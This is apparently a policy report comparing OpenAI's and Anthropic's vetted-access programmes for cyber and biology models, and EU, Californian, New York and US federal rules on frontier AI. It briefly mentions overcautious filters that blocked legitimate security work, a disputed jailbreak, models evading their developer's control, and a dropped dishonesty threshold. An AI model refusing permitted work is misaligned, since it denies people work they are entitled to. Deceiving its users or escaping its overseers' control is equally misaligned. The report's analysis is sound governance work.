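| After a refusal | Another attempt if the system offers one; support staff cannot change the result | A new application after seven days |

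The two "Red" tiers still refuse different requests, although they look equivalent. Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until it fails, in every tier. A hospital could not use Claude to run such an attack on its own booking system, even to test whether the system would cope. OpenAI's terms for organisations also list denial of service as abuse, but they exempt authorised security testing that does no real-world harm, so OpenAI might allow the same test.

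OpenAI words its terms more tightly for government users. Its extra terms for government access prohibit denial of service, phishing and offensive operations, and do not repeat the general exemption for authorised testing. A ministry that wanted to send its own staff fake phishing emails as training would have to ask whether that exemption still applied.

Both companies also keep some safeguards on after they approve a customer. At OpenAI, a filter outside the model can still block a request or send it to another model, and the model can still refuse. Anthropic warns that its classifiers, which it is still refining, may interrupt work that a customer's tier allows.

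### Data, clouds and resellers

A company that relaxes a model's refusals relies more on monitoring how people use it. For this reason, OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention, where the company keeps no record of a customer's requests. It was especially concerned about access through other companies' platforms, where it might not know who the user was or what the request was for.

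Anthropic requires retention for everyone in its programme unless they already have an exemption, as described earlier for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI decides on retention separately. Before a project can use GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention, the customer must set up a system called Private Safety Processing.

These rules affect agencies that buy their computing from a cloud provider. Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers many companies' models, does not yet let Anthropic staff review requests that automatic filters flag. Anthropic therefore admits Bedrock customers only if they have a retention exemption. It offers all three tiers through a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, and through Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

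OpenAI offers Daybreak on Bedrock with GPT-5.6 models, while customers who go directly to OpenAI can apply for GPT-6 Cyber. In both cases the AI company still approves the customer, so Amazon's approval of an agency as a cloud customer is not enough to give it access.

### Losing access

Individuals can lose access to OpenAI's restricted capabilities without misusing them. They need a paid plan, stricter account security and at least one physical security key, and OpenAI can withdraw approval if they stop meeting these requirements. Anyone who loses access this way must verify their identity again and reapply, even if they buy a new key, and approval is not guaranteed.

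OpenAI may suspend or end an organisation's access without a refund. False information on the application form is a material breach of the contract. If someone misuses an organisation's credentials and a third party claims damages, the organisation must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on its liability do not apply. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt.

TechInformed reported that OpenAI, in an action plan published in April, wanted to be able to tighten filters, cut usage quotas, require a new login or move a user to a lower tier, as well as remove access altogether. These options would let the company match its response to the evidence. If a tester's account suddenly started scanning a foreign bank at night, for example, OpenAI could require a new login before deciding whether to cut off the firm.

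Neither programme offers much recourse to an applicant who thinks the decision was wrong. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic's staff can look at a person's verification records to review an appeal, according to *Identity verification on Claude*, but the published remedy for applicants rejected by the Cyber Verification Program is to apply again, preferably with better evidence.

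One applicant reported in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, that their application failed even though they had passed the identity check by Persona, an outside contractor. OpenAI's support said it had no way to find out why. Anthropic, which also uses Persona, had accepted the same person into its programme at once. This is a single complaint, and the applicant suspected a bug, but it's a reminder that proving your identity is only part of either company's test.

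### Biology programmes

OpenAI has one application for using its mainline models in biology and another for GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model. Organisations that want to use the mainline models for work such as vaccine development or genomics apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, customers with Enterprise or Business agreements can request GPT-Rosalind, and academic laboratories at American universities can apply through a separate plan.

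The terms for the mainline models make the customer organisation responsible for more of the policing than the cyber terms do. OpenAI asks the organisation to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against rogue insiders, and a named person who oversees access. The organisation must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Approval for cyber work does not carry over to this programme, so a drug company that wanted to use Mythos both to defend its network and to design molecules would need approval under both. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledged that the public model was not yet usable for professional biology research, because requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design fell back to Opus 5.

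Checking an organisation does not show what its members are doing. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* described requests that reached Claude through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The researchers had tried to hide the purpose of their work. In biology, each request can look legitimate while adding to a dangerous project, so a company needs to see many requests together and know who sent them. Both are harder when a platform pools its users' requests.

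### Applying from outside the United States

OpenAI has a separate application form for governments, but does not offer Daybreak in every region. It launched an EU Cyber Action Plan in early May 2026. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which OpenAI published in July, reported that the company had since worked with EU and national cyber agencies, private partners and operators of critical infrastructure to equip them with its most advanced cyber models. The European Commission's plan on cybersecurity and AI also calls for secure access to such systems. OpenAI's account doesn't name the agencies, say how many there were or list the models each received, so other European agencies could not use it to work out what to request.

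Anthropic has been less consistent about who gets access. In June, its roughly 200 participants included governments as well as companies, according to Axios. But when Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of American organisations could use it. Anthropic said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it was coordinating with the US government to admit more partners in the US and abroad.

The current application page has a category for government red teams (staff who test their own government's systems by attacking them) and sets no nationality requirement. A team must name its leader, give its rough size, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide evidence of skill, such as a certificate or a redacted report.

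Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, the highest tier. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test systems such as power grids, and describe in detail what they can't do with the middle tier. A European agency that wanted to test its national grid might therefore have to show American officials which attacks it planned to try. That is a much bigger request than a photo ID, though some agencies will accept it from an ally.

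### How often do the checks fail?

An agency can learn a lot about these programmes from public pages, but not how well the checks work. On its programme page, neither company gives the share of applicants it rejects, the number of members it has removed, or how often it has admitted someone it should have refused.

OpenAI has acknowledged a technical fault in its verification process. It corrected the fault, removed access from the affected individual accounts in Daybreak Blue, and apologised. Its notice does not include the number of accounts, how long the fault lasted, or whether anyone misused the access. Without these details, a government cannot tell whether the fault was minor, such as five accounts for a day, or serious enough to ask questions about, such as 500 accounts for two months.

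The number of wrongly admitted people would not show how well a company's check works either. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them are criminals, and the check stops 90% of the criminals. Ten get in. At another company, 10,000 people also apply, but only ten are criminals and the check stops none of them. Ten get in there too, although the check is useless. To tell the two checks apart, a government would need to submit fake applications, or have an auditor do it, and see how many pass.

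Outsiders also can't see the opposite error, rejecting honest applicants. A programme that rejects half of them leaves those defenders with weaker tools, yet it may look admirably strict. The forum complaint above could reflect a rare glitch or a common experience, and an agency can't tell which from the programme's pages.

### Should access be broad or narrow?

OpenAI favors broad access. Attackers already use AI for phishing, reconnaissance and malware, and the company argues that restricting the best tools to a few large companies would leave everyone else to face those attacks without them. It doesn't think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and would rather rely on identity checks and other objective signals that it can automate. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

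Anthropic defended its narrow start in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published in June, arguing that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a model's cyber abilities. Making the safeguards both strong and precise was especially hard. A week later the company released a public model of the same class, Fable 5, but its filters were so cautious that they also blocked some legitimate security work.

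More users mean more chances of a leak. If each user had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of misusing the access or losing the account to a criminal, a programme with 40 users would have about a 4% chance of at least one such case in a year. With 3,000 users, the chance would be about 95%. This calculation depends on the number of people, so 40 organisations with 75 users each are no safer than 3,000 individuals unless the organisations supervise their staff better. They may well do so, since they have security departments and could lose their contracts.

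Giving a few companies access to a model can protect many people who never use it. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw in its own software, the fix protects hundreds of millions of customers, which is a strong argument for starting with such companies. Starting with them helps much less with the ageing, custom-built software at a water utility, because no large vendor will examine it.

OpenAI's April plan would reach small utilities, hospitals and school districts through trusted intermediaries, such as the firms that manage their security. TechInformed pointed out that this moves the risk to the intermediaries. It cited figures from the security company Guardz showing that 26% of detections involved abuse of remote-management tools, which such firms use to maintain clients' machines. An attacker who took over one of these firms might get into its clients' networks and also gain its AI access.

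Anthropic has tried to share the benefits of Claude Mythos 5 without widening direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, which it published in August, described building the model into security products that defenders already use. A customer can get a list of flaws and suggested repairs without being able to ask the model for an attack. This seems the best compromise for organisations that only want their software fixed, though it is of little use to a red team, whose job is to attack.

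Since April, OpenAI and Anthropic have partly swapped places as the more open and the more closed company. An independent researcher can now apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, which provides Mythos 5.2 with fewer cyber restrictions. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. At OpenAI, the researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards in that tier, and only organisations can apply for Red.

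### No gate for open weights

All these programmes require the company to run the model itself. A developer that releases open weights could ask for a passport before the first download, but it would have no control over copies made after that. A "reduced refusals" tier would also be of little use, because users could retrain the model to refuse less.

Restricting access to hosted models may therefore only delay attackers from getting these capabilities. In February, OpenAI expected many models with strong cyber skills to become widely available soon, some with open weights, and gave this as a reason to get its own models to defenders first. Anthropic warned in April that abilities like Mythos Preview's would soon spread, perhaps to developers less committed to safety. If the companies are right, the delay is most useful when defenders use it to repair software, because a repaired flaw stays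 repaired whichever model an attacker has.

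## What do existing laws make companies report, and in whose words?

Much of what governments know about these programmes comes from pages that the companies chose to publish. The law now also requires frontier developers to put their safety practices in writing, in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026. These laws specify which subjects a company must cover and who receives the documents, but let the company choose the capability thresholds, the tests and most of the wording. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found signs of an emerging consensus on this approach of having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks.

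### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that can spread widely. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, so two companies can both assess systemic risk but consider disasters of very different sizes.

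A Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the Act binds non-signatories too. A signatory gives two main documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. The Model Report covers a single model and gives the assessment results and the company's reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The company has to publish summaries only where they help to assess or reduce the risks, so the AI Office may know much more about a model than a member state's ministry that wants to buy it.

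Every signatory to the Code must assess four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN); loss of control over a model; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. It then defines its own systemic risk tiers, at least one of which must describe capabilities its models don't yet have. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies to adapt, marks the passages that come from the Code. The tier definitions are not among them, and METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe them.

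METR's sample cyber tier describes a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the hypothetical developer in METR's sample would have to check the identity of anyone who wanted to use the model's advanced cyber abilities. Another developer could set the threshold at 40 hours, skip the identity check, and still have a tier to report. The AI Office would then have to decide whether that tier was good enough.

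These documents address access policies indirectly. METR's template lists staged access as a possible safety measure, so a company that limits a model to vetted users can cite the limit as part of its case that the risk is acceptable. The Code has no standard form for recording who qualifies for access, what they may do or how the company checked them.

Restricting access to a model may make it unclear whether the law applies. The law firm CMS asked in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* whether the EU had any authority over Anthropic's Mythos. The EU's AI Act covers models that a company places on the EU market, and cases where people in the EU use an AI system's output. CMS thought it unclear whether a model blocked in the EU but used to hack software there would meet either condition. A company's choice of customers could therefore determine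 whether it has to report to the AI Office at all.

### California

The main duties in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. This training threshold is ten times the one in the EU's presumption, so some models fall under European law but not Californian law. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), lawmakers loosened the bill by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million, dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

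SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must give the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions on them, which is the closest the law comes to requiring companies to report an access policy. The terms an agency most needs are those that apply only to vetted customers, such as Anthropic's limit of 75 users for Red Team Access, but a company could arguably leave these out because they are not generally applicable.

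Companies send two other kinds of report, both confidential, to California's Office of Emergency Services. One summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally and is normally due every three months. The other covers critical safety incidents and is usually due within 15 days. The public will get only an anonymised annual summary of the incidents, starting in 2027.

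California law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

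Suppose criminals use a model to lock the computers of 300 hospitals, at a cost of $4 million each. The total of $1.2 billion is over SB 53's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe if the attack counts as one incident, but each hospital is far below it if counted separately. The attack may also fall outside the definition if the criminals directed the model at every step, because the cyber clause covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. The weapons clause has no such limit. OpenAI and Anthropic vet their cyber customers mainly to keep hacking help away from human attackers, but SB 53's definition largely excludes attacks that humans direct.

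SB 53's definition of an incident also has a gap. If thieves copy a model's weights, every restriction on who may use it stops working, and a government would want to know at once. The EU's Code requires companies to report the theft within five days, but under SB 53 it is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. A federal draft bill from June 2026 would have been broader. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the privacy think tank FPF, the draft did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and a safety event could be reportable without actual harm.

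SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds for spotting potentially catastrophic abilities. The company must explain in its framework how it defines and assesses those thresholds.

### New York follows California

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state agreed to amend it to follow California's law closely, and it uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

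| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Safety and Security Framework; Model Report | Safety framework; transparency report | Safety framework; transparency report |
| Who sees them | The AI Office; the public gets summaries where needed | The public, with some redactions; incident and internal-use reports go to the state | The public; incident reports go to the state |
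| What the law defines | Systemic risk, without figures; four risks to assess | Catastrophic risk, with figures | Catastrophic risk, with the same figures |
| What the company defines | Tiers, tests and acceptable risk | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | Thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover since 2 August 2026 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation since January 2026 | Not yet in force |

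Illinois has passed a similar law that adds independent audits. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, wants more states to do the same, so that matching laws together form a national standard. Lehane is OpenAI's head of global affairs, and the company would plainly rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Matching laws make comparison easier because a company doesn't have to describe catastrophe differently for each state. But a state that copies California's law also lets each company set its own thresholds.

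### Fines for broken promises

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but one developer's promises can still be weaker than another's.

A company that promises to have an outside laboratory test every model before release, and skips the test once, could face a fine of up to $1 million. A second company that has never promised or done outside testing has violated nothing, although its models have had less scrutiny than the first company's. Its lawyers might reasonably advise it to keep its framework vague.

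Under SB 53's minimum requirements, a company cannot skip the framework, ignore a required subject, hide a reportable incident or make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. None of these rules limits how dangerous a model may be or sets how strong its safeguards must be. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it applies mitigations, and then to do what it described. Anterola and colleagues describe both SB 53 and the RAISE Act as requiring companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, which overstates what SB 53 requires.

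It can be hard to prove that a company broke a promise it wrote itself. The advocacy group ARI gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which reached the company's High level for cybersecurity in early 2026. Critics alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A regulator would have to settle what the framework required before it could judge whether OpenAI had complied.

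Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have announced a fine against a frontier developer under these rules by early December 2026. The Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months by then, so the lack of an announcement from it is weak evidence of anything.

The argument for this kind of law is that rigid technical rules would go out of date. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, praising the flexibility it leaves developers in how they apply safety measures and arguing that companies could no longer abandon their commitments "quietly". The point about flexibility is fair, given how often Anthropic has had to rewrite its own thresholds, but there is now some evidence that companies can still abandon commitments quietly.

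### Changing the promise

A company can change a commitment it finds inconvenient. Under SB 53, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material modification. Under the EU's Code, it should provide a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and it must send the update to the AI Office within five business days.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested how much readers learn from such explanations. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks. Eight of the revisions came with the company's own account of the revision, and these eight contained 392 material changes. For 64% of those changes, someone who read only the company's account would not learn both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30%, the account did not mention even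 the general kind of commitment involved.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. In their accounts of the revisions, companies failed to identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

AI models did much of the coding, and no second person independently checked Zhu's judgements. The 30% figure is the less certain of the two main results, because it was 53% before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. The 64% figure hardly changed. It was no lower for revisions made after SB 53 took effect (67%) than for earlier ones (60%), but with only eight revisions, the difference could easily be chance.

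An open change can matter just as much. In April 2026 Meta changed its policy for models at its High level from not releasing them to releasing them with mitigations, and recorded the change in its changelog. California can now hold Meta only to the newer promise.

Elon Musk's company xAI went further in June 2026. Its earlier framework required a model to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK before release. The new version replaces that limit with a general statement that xAI applies acceptance criteria with a margin of security. Zhu counted 44 material changes in this revision and found no changelog, announcement or other account of them. It is hard to see how that satisfies a duty to publish a justification, unless xAI considered none of the changes a "material modification", a term SB 53 does not define.

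Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. Officials could then see when a company had lowered its own minimum, though there would still be no common minimum.

### One OpenAI document for two legal systems

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, addresses legal requirements in both California and the EU. It is the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, but for the EU it is only the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework, so the AI Office may hold a fuller version. OpenAI also kept its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) called that framework the foundation of its approach and said the new one applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

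Some of the wording in the new document's definitions comes from the laws. Its description of cyber offence follows the Code almost phrase for phrase. Its description of loss of control combines the Code's description of models that nobody can direct or shut down with California's list of crimes: murder, assault, extortion and theft. OpenAI uses "systemic risk" to mean both the European concept and California's "catastrophic risk".

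The merger is imperfect because OpenAI's definition includes risks of "greater than 50 fatalities", whereas SB 53 counts both deaths and serious injuries. An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 60 would exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's broader wording about severe harm probably covers such an attack anyway, but a reader comparing numbers would use the wrong one.

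The danger levels come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Tier 3 for cyber offence repeats the framework's Critical level word for word. Tier 2 repeats most of the High level but adds that the model gives substantial uplift to "small organizations", while High doesn't specify an attacker. The biological tiers follow the same pattern, and biological Tier 2 keeps High's comparison with the tools of 2021.

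The two documents use matching words for different scales of harm. Under the Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The legal document's figures are 50 deaths and $1 billion. OpenAI notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. A regulator who reads "Tier 2" as another name for "High" will be right about the ability but may misjudge the scale of harm OpenAI had in mind when it chose the safeguards.

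OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation yet. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release deals with the risk better than testing beforehand. Anthropic has a Tier 2 for manipulation. When it tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, the score fell within the range for that tier. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and measured the effect on simulated people. If the AI Office asked both companies about manipulation, it could receive a research plan from OpenAI and an inconclusive test result from Anthropic.

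### The cyber tiers that researchers missed

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues reported that Anthropic had no cyber threshold. This was correct for the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, but its document for regulators, the Frontier Compliance Framework, has two cyber tiers. Jackson and colleagues had mentioned these tiers in a note six months earlier.

Anthropic set out the current tiers in the system card for Mythos 5.1. The table compares them with OpenAI's.

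| Tier in the legal framework | Cyber ability | Equivalent in the company's own safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 1 | Help no better than public sources, or material technical help with attacks that use known methods | None |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Substantial uplift to small organisations by removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | High, in nearly the same words |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | Unaided zero-day exploits against many well-defended critical systems, or new kinds of attack from a general goal | Critical, in the same words |
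| Anthropic, Tier 1 | Meaningful technical help with attacks that use known methods; large operations still need human input | None |
| Anthropic, Tier 2 | Complete operations without human help, including new attack techniques and the ability to adapt to keep a foothold | None |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's first tiers sound alike, but Anthropic's Tier 2 is closer to OpenAI's Tier 3, and Anthropic has no equivalent of OpenAI's Tier 2. A model that could break into a reasonably well-defended network alone, using only known techniques, would be Tier 2 at OpenAI. It would fit neither of Anthropic's descriptions exactly, because it needs no human help but doesn't invent new techniques.

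Anthropic's Tier 1 covers a wide range of capability, as Mythos 5.1 shows. The model produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts against a test version of Firefox that lacked some of the browser's usual defences. Anthropic still kept it in Tier 1 because it had not yet seen the model develop new offensive techniques, though it acknowledged that the model was getting closer to Tier 2. Anthropic also gave the public version extra cyber safeguards, so an official could not have told from the tier alone how freely people could use the model.

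Ranking models by tier number can produce an order that is probably wrong. GPT-5.5's High rating from April 2026 corresponds to Tier 2. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 in September, when it was the strongest cyber model the company had released. Anthropic's changelog lists no substantive change to the cyber tiers between March and September, so the earlier and weaker Mythos Preview was presumably no higher than Tier 1. Yet Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 in the simulated 32-step attack.

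The choice of document also affects what a government can enforce. The researchers who found no cyber threshold had read the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary and so carries less legal weight than the compliance framework. Commitments can also move between the two documents. When Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026, its commitments on security audits moved to the compliance framework, and Zhu found that the company never connected the two when it explained the revision.

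A record of the document needs to include its version as well as its name. Anthropic revised the tiers for all its main risk categories on 2 March 2026, after Jackson and colleagues had written their note. By the time Zhu collected the documents, the three versions before July's were no longer on the company's portal. A reader can see Anthropic's list of the changes but cannot check it against the old text. An official comparing companies would benefit from saving a dated copy of each framework, since the company may not keep one online.

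### What the bills in Congress would standardise

Three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law, would give a federal regulator a say in these decisions. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create that regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

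The FRONTIER Act is the closest to the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that large developers would have to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. The newsletter Policy Gradients noted that the July version would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Transformer, the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so companies nationwide would have to file similar reports but could use different thresholds in them.

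Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company released an advanced model. This could produce a common minimum standard even if Congress never wrote one into law. A regulator that approved one company's model and refused another's would have to explain the difference, and developers would soon learn what approval required.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The evaluators would help most with comparing companies, because the same team could run the same test on two companies' models with the same computing budget. Most of the draft's measures would start after 18 months.

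A new Congress takes office in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again. The executive branch already tests models for dangerous cyber abilities under Executive Order 14409, using its own classified threshold.

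## What happened when the US government set its own terms for access?

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, giving the US government two labels that could apply across companies. A "covered frontier model" is a model whose cyber abilities pass a classified test. A "trusted partner" is an organisation that gets such a model before general release. One group of officials would run the same test on different companies' models, allowing comparisons that the companies' own thresholds don't. But the government has kept the test, the threshold and the list of partners secret, so most people who need to compare models can't use the labels.

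### How the order works

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the official text of the order, requires security agencies to develop a classified way to measure models' advanced cyber abilities and to set the threshold for the label. After consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model is covered. The test concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

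The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to select the trusted partners.

The 30 days in the order run up to the date when the company plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as the period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can then have the model before the public does. If the government receives a model on 1 September, partners might get it on 1 October and the public on 1 December. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described an earlier draft in May that asked for access at least 90 days before public release. In this example, the public also waits about 90 days under the final version, even though its stated period is only 30.

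Other parts of the order concern cyber defence. Officials must help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws so that organisations don't duplicate each other's work. When the White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle, officials declined to name the companies taking part (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

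Finally, the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI. This gives developers limited protection, because the clause applies only to that section and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Those powers include export control, which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

### The June restrictions

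Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed the company to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off every customer to avoid the problems of blocking only foreign nationals, according to Louise Marie Hurel's RUSI commentary, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. A bank in New York, for example, may have hundreds of foreign staff, and an AI company cannot easily tell when one of them is using its model.

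The government and Anthropic disagreed about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research behind the concern and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Without published criteria, outsiders couldn't tell how serious a flaw had to be for the government to act.

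On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers the administration had approved, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It had rated Sol High for cybersecurity, the same level as GPT-5.5, which it had made generally available in April. A government comparing OpenAI's ratings would have expected the same access for both models.

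Hours later, Anthropic said that it could restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it was the version with more safeguards. One plausible reason is that officials could check a short list of Mythos users, while Fable would be open to anyone.

The Anthropic shutdown lasted 19 days and OpenAI's restricted period lasted two weeks, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026). Both happened before the government had finished the framework. Representative Lori Trahan complained that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" without a law or a process.

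### The August framework

Officials described the finished framework to invited companies at the White House on 4 August and said they did not plan to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, is the main public account of its contents and relies on people briefed on the meetings. Those people said that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions.

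The differences between this wording and the order's could matter. "National security risks" might include biological weapons, whereas the order's test concerns cyber abilities. "State-of-the-art" also depends on which other models exist. A model could be covered in August but not in December because better models had been released, even if it was still just as good at breaking into a hospital's network.

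The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that the exemption includes Chinese models, some of which rival the best American ones. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that administration officials were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

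Nobody can recall open weights after release, but a developer could still let officials test them beforehand, so the exemption for open models isn't technically necessary. A practical argument for it is that few Chinese developers would probably join a voluntary scheme, so including open models would mainly burden American ones. But the exemption also means that the "covered frontier model" label doesn't depend on ability alone. If an open model and a closed one got identical scores on the NSA's test, only the closed one could receive the label.

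The people briefed on the meetings also said the models would stay in high-security environments during the 30-day review, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release, which should make the results more relevant to customers.

### Who counts as a trusted partner?

By July, the government was approving the customer lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, according to CNBC reporting cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. In August, De Mooy wrote that roughly 100 organisations had been approved and that nobody had published the eligibility criteria. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White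 House's AI Whitelist* described partner status as possibly one of the most sought-after things in corporate America.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework and related records on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, The Information reported in November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

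The refusal came with an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. In another 28 records, mostly emails, the government told AI companies which trusted partners it had cleared to receive a covered model early. The first dates from 25 June, so the government was clearing partners more than a month before it finished the rules.

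The government withheld these emails partly because, it said, the partner lists derive from confidential customer lists the companies had submitted. This suggests that the companies propose names and officials approve them. If so, a security firm on OpenAI's list and another on Anthropic's could both become trusted partners after the quite different checks described earlier. The government may add its own checks, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

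The records also link each clearance to a particular model. A utility that was a trusted partner for one company's model in July may have no right to another company's model in September. An agency shouldn't read the "trusted partner" label as a general security clearance unless the government confirms that it is one.

### What one label can tell an agency

The system could solve much of the comparison problem for officials who can see the classified results. The NSA can give two companies' models the same tasks, computing budget and number of attempts, and can set one threshold for both. Under company frameworks, each company makes all of these choices itself.

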